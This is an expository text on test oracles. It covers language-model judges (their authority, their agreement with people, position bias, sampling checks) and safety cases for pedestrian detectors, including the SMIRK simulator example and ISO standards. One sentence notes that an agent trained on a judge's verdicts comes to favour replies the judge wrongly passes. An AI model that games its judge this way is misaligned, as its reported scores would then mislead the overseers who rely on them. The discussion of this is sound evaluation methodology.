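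Specific criteria make graders agree. *SecRespond* (2026) tests agents that investigate and repair computer systems after a break-in, and uses three language models to grade them against a rubric. A security expert graded ten runs on each of 60 randomly chosen criteria without seeing the models' grades. On 98% of the criteria, the expert and the models differed by at most one point, and the models were slightly stricter. This is good evidence that models can apply that rubric much as the expert does. But there was only one expert, and because the expert and the models used the same rubric, the comparison would not reveal a missing criterion.

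### Where a model judge gets its authority

A model judge is a language model that evaluates an output, often using a rubric, and returns a verdict such as a score or a choice between two answers. It can recognise that "departing 9:40" and "leaves at twenty to ten" mean the same, which counting shared words can't do, and it costs far less than an expert.

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, argue that the phrase "LLM as a judge" describes how somebody reached a verdict and gives no reason to trust it. They propose asking what one would point to if someone disputed the verdict. They reviewed 83 studies in which a language model supplies the oracle for a piece of software, either by writing a test or by judging the output itself, and sorted them by the main source of authority:

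| What the verdict rests on | Studies |
|---|---|
| A written description of the intended behaviour | 35 |
| The current code or its existing tests | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 |
| Criteria that a person supplied for the occasion | 7 |
| A separate program for the same task | 5 |
| An earlier version of the program | 2 |
| General signs of failure, such as crashes | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how Mughal and Bilal chose the studies, since detecting a crash doesn't require a language model. Of the 22 studies that used a model as judge, nine relied mainly on the model's own knowledge and eight on a written description. Suppose two judges reject an airline agent's reply because it doesn't mention a fee. One was given the airline's fare rules, so a tester can look up the rule. The other relies only on general knowledge of airlines, which may be wrong for this one. Mughal and Bilal's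 argument about which sources deserve trust is conceptual, and they did not measure whether judges with a written description make fewer mistakes.

### How well judges agree with people

The largest recent comparison is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, who tested 21 models available by April 2026 on three sets of answers with human or otherwise trusted verdicts. They argue that the usual measure, the percentage of verdicts that match, flatters the judges because some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

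κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If "first answer better" and "second answer better" are equally common, a judge that guesses is right half the time, so 85% agreement gives κ = 0.35/0.5 = 0.70.

On MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, even though it matched the experts in 84.9% of cases. If the two answers win about equally often, correcting for chance explains only part of that gap. Most of the rest probably comes from ties, which the 84.9% leaves out. *MindTailor* (2026) quotes figures from the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, in which two people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted and 81% when they didn't. A judge that matches people 85% of the time without ties therefore agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other, and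 a low kappa on this set reflects people's disagreement about the answers as much as the judge's quality.

JudgeBench is a better test of ability because its 350 items have objectively correct answers. The judges' κ scores on it ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Rankings did not hold across benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a team can't choose a judge by its rank on a general leaderboard.

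Researchers have documented several biases in model judges:

- *Position.* Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, or second. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away.
- *Length.* Earlier studies found that judges preferred longer answers. In this one, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for every judge, though only one grading instruction was in use.
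- *Family.* A judge may favour answers from its own model family. *SecRespond* looked for this and found little of it.

Asking a judge the same question twice would not reveal a bias toward answers in a particular position. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but had two of the strongest position biases in the study. Swapping the order of the answers is a metamorphic test of the judge, which should prefer the same answer in either order. A tester can record "no verdict" for pairs where the preference changes. As with mirrored street images, the test misses repeated mistakes, so a judge that makes the same mistake in both orders passes.

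### Whether the judging ever ends

If the oracle for a model judge is another model, that model needs an oracle too. Having several judges vote doesn't stop this regress, because models share errors, so even high agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, three model judges scored legal reasoning more alike than three human annotators did, but the judges' scores followed their own pattern rather than the human consensus. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow research-integrity rules, two judges agreed on 96.3% of about 20,500 answers, while pairs of human annotators agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of a smaller sample.

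The regress stops in practice when people check a sample. Suppose a judge passes 8,000 of 10,000 replies from the airline's agent. People then review 200 of them at random, 160 that passed and 40 that failed. They find that 24 of the 160 were wrong (15%) and 4 of the 40 were fine (10%). The estimated number of acceptable replies is

8,000 × 0.85 + 2,000 × 0.10 = 7,000

so the true rate is about 70%, and the judge's 80% was too high. The 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If the same people had reviewed 200 random replies without any judge, the margin would have been about 6. Ten thousand verdicts from a judge this unreliable are thus worth surprisingly little beyond the 200 human ones. A more accurate judge would narrow the margin further, but nobody can know how accurate it is without the sample.

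The sample has to include outputs that the judge passed as well as ones it failed. Liang and colleagues asked two doctoral students to examine 300 test inputs that had been discarded because accepted programs disagreed about them. Both students considered a weighted estimate of 94% of such inputs invalid and 4% valid, so the rule for discarding inputs rarely discarded valid ones. The students saw none of the inputs that the rule had kept, so their work couldn't show how many invalid ones it missed. Sampling each kind of case separately also helps. *SciIntBench* did this for five ways of phrasing a request and found that agreement, both among people and between people and judges, was lowest for covert requests.

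A tester can also check a judge with outputs that were deliberately made wrong. For example, if the tester changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in a correct reply, no expert has to confirm that the new reply is wrong. Only 13 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed tested their oracles with planted faults, while 52 compared them with existing oracles. However, planted faults may be easier to spot than the ones real systems produce.

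These measurements also go out of date. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the choice of judge as part of the measuring instrument, so a team that replaces its judge has to repeat the human check. The team should also repeat it after training an agent on the judge's verdicts, because training will favour replies that the judge wrongly passes, and a sample taken before training contains few of those.

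Mughal and Bilal themselves used a model judge to screen 2,245 publications for their review. It rejected 2,067, and two people then checked 207 of those rejections and found one mistake. At that rate, the 1,860 unchecked rejections would include about nine overlooked studies, but the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 50. This uncertainty is acceptable in the review because a few more studies would hardly change its counts. It might not be acceptable to an airline if each error meant a passenger with the wrong ticket.

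## What passed tests can show about the safety of perception

Before a company puts an automated car on the road, it has to argue that the car's pedestrian detector will rarely miss anyone. It does so in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the evidence comes from tests on a limited set of images, but the claim covers every image the car will record.

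### From verdicts to a failure rate

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, writes the claim as a contract. Whenever an input meets stated assumptions, the output must meet stated guarantees, such as locating objects to within 20 centimetres. No realistic detector manages this every time, so the company has to show that the failure rate in use is below an agreed limit. That rate is

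p = Σ P(x) × F(x)

where P(x) is the probability of meeting input x within the operational design domain, and F(x) is 1 if the output for x breaks the guarantees and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can calculate this sum for a city street. A test gives k failures in n samples, and the paper calls the difference between this estimated rate and the rate in use the "assurance gap".

The fraction k/n is a good estimate of p only if

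- the oracle's verdicts are right,
- the samples represent the operational design domain,
- the tests are independent of each other, and
- the failures that the oracle counts are the ones that endanger people.

### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose all four conditions hold and the detector passes all n tests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

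(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 tests without a miss. Even a detector twice as good as required, with one miss in 200,000, has a 22% chance of passing them all. If it does miss a pedestrian, the team can't repair the fault and repeat the same tests, because the team has then fitted the detector to them.

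Suppose the oracle detects only half of the failures. Each test then reveals a failure with probability p/2, so the bound rises to 6/n and the team needs 600,000 tests. In general, if the oracle detects a share s of the failures, the bound is 3/(s × n).

The team has to know s to use this formula, and an average value can mislead. An oracle might flag every missed adult in the open but no missed child behind a van. Its s could be 0.5 overall, but it would be zero for those children, so no number of passed tests would bound how often the detector misses them.

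### Why video frames are not separate tests

A camera that records 25 frames per second reaches the target of 300,000 frames in under three and a half hours, but many of those frames add little information. A woman who is in view for ten seconds appears in 250 of them, in the same coat and nearly the same light, and a detector that finds her in one frame will probably find her in the next.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for samples that come in groups. With n samples in groups of m, and a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the samples are worth about

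n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here are 300,000 frames from 1,200 pedestrians, all without a miss:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent tests | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | about 11,600 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.5 | about 2,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1 in 400 |

The team can't estimate ρ from its own results, because a recording without failures contains no information about how failures cluster. The cautious choice is to count pedestrians instead of frames. Even that may overstate the evidence if the 1,200 people all walked along the same few streets on the same sunny day.

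### Samples that differ from the road

Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. If 1% of the test cases are at night, the measured miss rate is about 0.12%. If 20% of the car's encounters with pedestrians are at night, the miss rate in use is 0.48%, four times the measured rate, even though the oracle judged every test case correctly.

A team that knows both shares can correct for this by weighting the night-time results more heavily. This works only for conditions that somebody thought to record, and the team needs enough night-time cases to estimate their miss rate. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* argues that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a task as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation that depends on assumptions about that distribution.

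### When nearly every alarm is false

A team may hope to avoid labelling by letting an automatic oracle judge everything its cars record. Suppose the detector fails in 1 of every 100,000 frames, and the oracle flags 95% of these failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the correct frames. Ten million frames then give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures (100) | 95 | 5 |
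| Correct frames (9,999,900) | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

Of the 10,095 flagged frames, only 95 (0.94%) contain a real failure. A team that counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of 0.1%, about 100 times too high. With a poor detector that fails in 1% of frames, 91% of the same oracle's flags would be correct. An oracle that worked well early in development can therefore become nearly useless for measuring the failure rate once the detector is good, just as a few wrong labels can outnumber the real errors when those are rare.

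Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve the problem. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.101% and the team believes it is 0.1%, the error is 1 in 100,000, as large as the failure rate the team wants to measure.

The flags are still useful for finding failures. At half a minute per frame, one person can check the 10,095 flagged frames in about 84 hours, whereas checking all ten million would take decades of full-time work. But the five failures the oracle missed are among almost ten million unflagged frames, and a random check of a few thousand of those would almost certainly miss all five. The team therefore needs separate evidence for the 95% figure, for instance from faults it has planted.

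### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is a complete worked example with public data and code. The SMIRK braking system exists only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is very simple: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. When the radar reports an object on a collision course, a neural network decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects images that look unlike the training data, and the car leaves the braking to the driver when an image is rejected.

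The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something harmless. Missing a pedestrian can easily be fatal, but the driver may still brake. Unnecessary braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to intervene.

Engineers who had not built the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images. These showed three human figures that were absent from the training data (a businesswoman, a boy and a male road worker), along with cubes and pyramids. The main results were:

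| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The anomaly detector was needed to meet the limit on false positives, but it made misses much more common. In the last row, the complete component fails the team's written requirement that 99% of the five-image runs have at most one miss. The results section applies a limit of 3% instead and reports a pass.

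The miss rate also differs between the three figures, which the average does not show. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the road worker. Each figure appears in roughly 29,000 of the images taken within 50 metres, so the complete component misses the road worker in about 9% of the worker's images at that range, above the 7% limit. The network and the anomaly detector were trained on three adults in casual and business clothes, so the detector probably classed the worker's clothing as abnormal. The team checked the limits separately only for the boy, whom it considered the most difficult case.

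The images also provide less evidence than their number suggests. They come from 1,888 simulated scenes, about 110 images per scene. The car stood still in every scene, and the scenes differ only in a few settings, such as the figure, its speed and its starting point.

A miss rate per image doesn't show how many people are in danger, either. At ten images per second, the car records about 40 images in the four seconds before a collision. A miss rate of 7% could mean that the system misses each person in two or three of those images, which does little harm, or that it never detects 7% of people. The requirement about five-image runs is meant to distinguish these cases, so the looser limit is more worrying.

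The count of false positives, by contrast, overstated the danger of needless braking, even though the labels were exact. Without the anomaly detector, roughly half of the false positives within 80 metres were detections of real children, for whom braking would have been right. They counted as false because the predicted box overlapped the reference box too little. In one image, the reference box was probably much too large because a single pixel of the pedestrian showed below the visible arm.

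The team then tested the whole braking system. Six variables, such as the pedestrian's appearance, speed and crossing angle, gave 2,430 possible combinations. The team used a program to choose 25 of them, aiming to include every pair of values at least once. But 25 scenarios can't include all 30 pairings of the six appearances with the five angles, and none of them has the child running straight towards the car.

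SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 tests, and did so again when the team repeated them with small random changes. It passed every test, although it hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25. In one, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car barely slowed down. In the other, a woman started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before it hit her. Both count as passes because the tests required SMIRK only to start emergency braking, not to avoid a collision. For 25 independent random tests, the bound on the failure rate would be about 11%, but the team chose these tests systematically, so even that figure is only a rough guide.

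The rest of the safety case depends on argument. The team followed AMLAS, a University of York process that calls for 34 documents on matters such as requirements, data and test results. Experts from the partner organisations inspected the requirements and the data specification and judged that the requirements follow from the hazards and that the data are sufficient. The 93% limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked in the simulator that the limit worked for SMIRK but did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries.

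The team concludes that the evidence is sufficient for the simulated road, but warns against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. It also points out that the simulated scenes contain almost nothing the network could mistake for a pedestrian, because they include only what a programmer puts there. A real country road would have scarecrows, signposts and shadows.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions such as software bugs and broken hardware. A detector that misses a road worker because its training data contained no similar clothes has no such malfunction. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise from limits in the specification or the technology, even when every part works as designed.

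ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion for each safety goal, which can be a number such as a tolerable accident rate. Engineers then have to work out what the criterion means for perception, test known hazardous scenarios, and estimate how likely the car is to encounter unknown ones. The standard lets the company choose the numbers. Sahu and Carlan (2024) write in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that the standard also calls for test data that approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

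ISO/PAS 8800, published at the end of 2024, builds on ISO 21448 and specifically covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data for training and testing. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for a detector.

A company therefore can't show that its perception system is safe by citing a score that a standard prescribes or a high place on a leaderboard. Gauerhof notes that the best method on a benchmark may still not be good enough, while one with a lower average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements. Hoss and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021 and considered safety-aware perception testing an open issue. The company can at least make its rule for counting failures transparent, as Hoss recommends, so that an assessor can judge whether it counts the right ones.

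### Four levels of doubt

An assessor also has to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves. For this, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adapts a scale from the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to a pedestrian detector that passed all its tests, the four levels might look like this:

| Level | Source of doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Whether somebody happens to step out from behind a van |
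| 2 | Limited precision of the estimate | The bound of 3/n |
| 3 | Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | Few test images show road workers |
| 4 | Incomplete knowledge of how things are connected | Nobody can fully say what counts as a pedestrian |

More tests of the same kind reduce the doubt at level 2 but not at levels 3 and 4. A million more images of people in business suits would have narrowed SMIRK's confidence intervals without revealing the problem with the road worker. A narrow confidence interval can therefore make safety seem more certain than it is.

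The paper combines this scale with an earlier method for finding doubt in three places: the context an argument assumes, the evidence itself, and the inference from evidence to claim. It applies the combination to a detector for unfamiliar inputs, like the one in SMIRK. The context is doubtful because nobody can define an unfamiliar pedestrian without first defining a familiar one. The evidence is weak because such inputs are rare. The inference may fail because unfamiliar inputs might not cause most of the dangerous misses.

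The paper suggests dealing with the missing definition of "pedestrian" by detecting all obstacles instead, restricting where the car may drive, and continuing to collect observations after the car goes into service. SMIRK's simple road is one such driving restriction, which makes the safety argument stronger but the product less useful.

The scale helps an assessor see which doubts further testing can't remove, but it gives no overall number. Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a whole safety case from confidence in each part, but according to the paper, those starting values are themselves matters of judgement. The paper's own scale also depends on judgement, since two assessors could disagree about whether the road worker example reflects a gap in the data or the team's failure to understand its task.

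### The case for several test sets

Addressing each kind of doubt requires different data, which is a good reason to build several test sets for one perception function, as Abrecht and colleagues recommend.

A random sample of ordinary driving can be used to estimate the failure rate, but it will contain few rare dangers. Engineers can instead collect those dangers on purpose. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* does this with WildDash, a set of street scenes built around known visual hazards, which also includes negative tests. Such a set can expose weaknesses quickly, but its failure rate doesn't measure how often a car will fail in use. If a detector misses 10% of people in a set of scenes with fog and glare, it could still miss either 1% or 0.01% on an average day.

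A third purpose is coverage. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* describes scenes by their context and appearance and uses a program to choose a set of manageable size that is guaranteed to contain the required combinations of features. The guarantee covers only the listed features, and a set that covers every pair of features still leaves out many triples. For example, it could include children at dusk, children in the rain and rain at dusk, but no child in the rain at dusk.

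Sahu and Carlan propose a way to build a test set for finding defects. Engineers choose a measure of data quality, such as how many combinations of weather and lighting the set covers, and add images until the set reaches a target on that measure. They then test the component again. If its score falls, the new images are good tests because they have uncovered weaknesses. Scores fell in trials with stop signs and railway tracks.

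This reverses the usual incentive to choose data that raises the score, but a falling score is weak evidence that the new images are useful. Wrong labels also lower the score, so a filter that keeps whatever lowers it will tend to collect labelling mistakes. Someone has to check the labels before the new images can count as evidence of defects.

A team can use a list of possible problems to start deciding which test sets it needs. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) names fourteen in four groups: the open world in which the car drives, the preparation of data, the characteristics of neural networks, and the way engineers evaluate them. It recommends that anyone who proposes a remedy state which concern it addresses and to what extent. A safety case that gave the same information for every test set would at least show which concerns had no test.

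### Why partial oracles may not add up

Using several test sets and oracles helps most when they miss different failures. Suppose human labels expose 90% of a detector's failures, a second detector exposes 70%, and a rule about successive frames exposes 50%. If they miss failures independently, only 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5% escape all three. But suppose 8% of the failures involve children hidden so well that the annotators and the second detector miss them, and the detector under test misses them in every frame, so the rule finds no inconsistency. Then at least 8% escape, and adding a mirror test or another detector trained on the same labels won't change that.

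A method from wildlife research seems able to estimate the number of failures that every oracle missed. Biologists estimate a population by marking and releasing some animals, then checking how many of the next catch have marks. The SMIRK team used the same idea to estimate how much work remained after its expert inspections. If oracle A finds *a* failures, oracle B finds *b*, and *c* of these are found by both, the estimated total, including failures both missed, is *a* × *b* / *c*.

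Take a detector with 100 failures, of which A finds 80 and B finds 60:

| | Independent oracles | Oracles with similar weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 48 | 56 |
| Found by at least one | 92 | 84 |
| Estimated total | 100 | about 86 |
| Estimated number still hidden | 8 | about 2 |
| True number still hidden | 8 | 16 |

When the oracles have similar weaknesses, twice as many failures stay hidden, but the estimate falls to a quarter of what it was. The oracles also agree more often, so the result looks more trustworthy even though it is less so.

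Extra oracles can still help, as in the right-hand column, where B found four failures that A had missed. But a team can't multiply its oracles' miss rates without evidence that they miss different things, and that evidence can come only from a source that doesn't share their weaknesses. For example, a child hidden behind a van can be visible to a drone above the street, or in a later frame after she steps out.

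Reports from cars already in use are another such source, which is why *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* treats the safety case as something a company must keep revising. If a new kind of failure occurs on the road, the company may have to restrict where the car drives, or withdraw it, until its safety case accounts for the failure.
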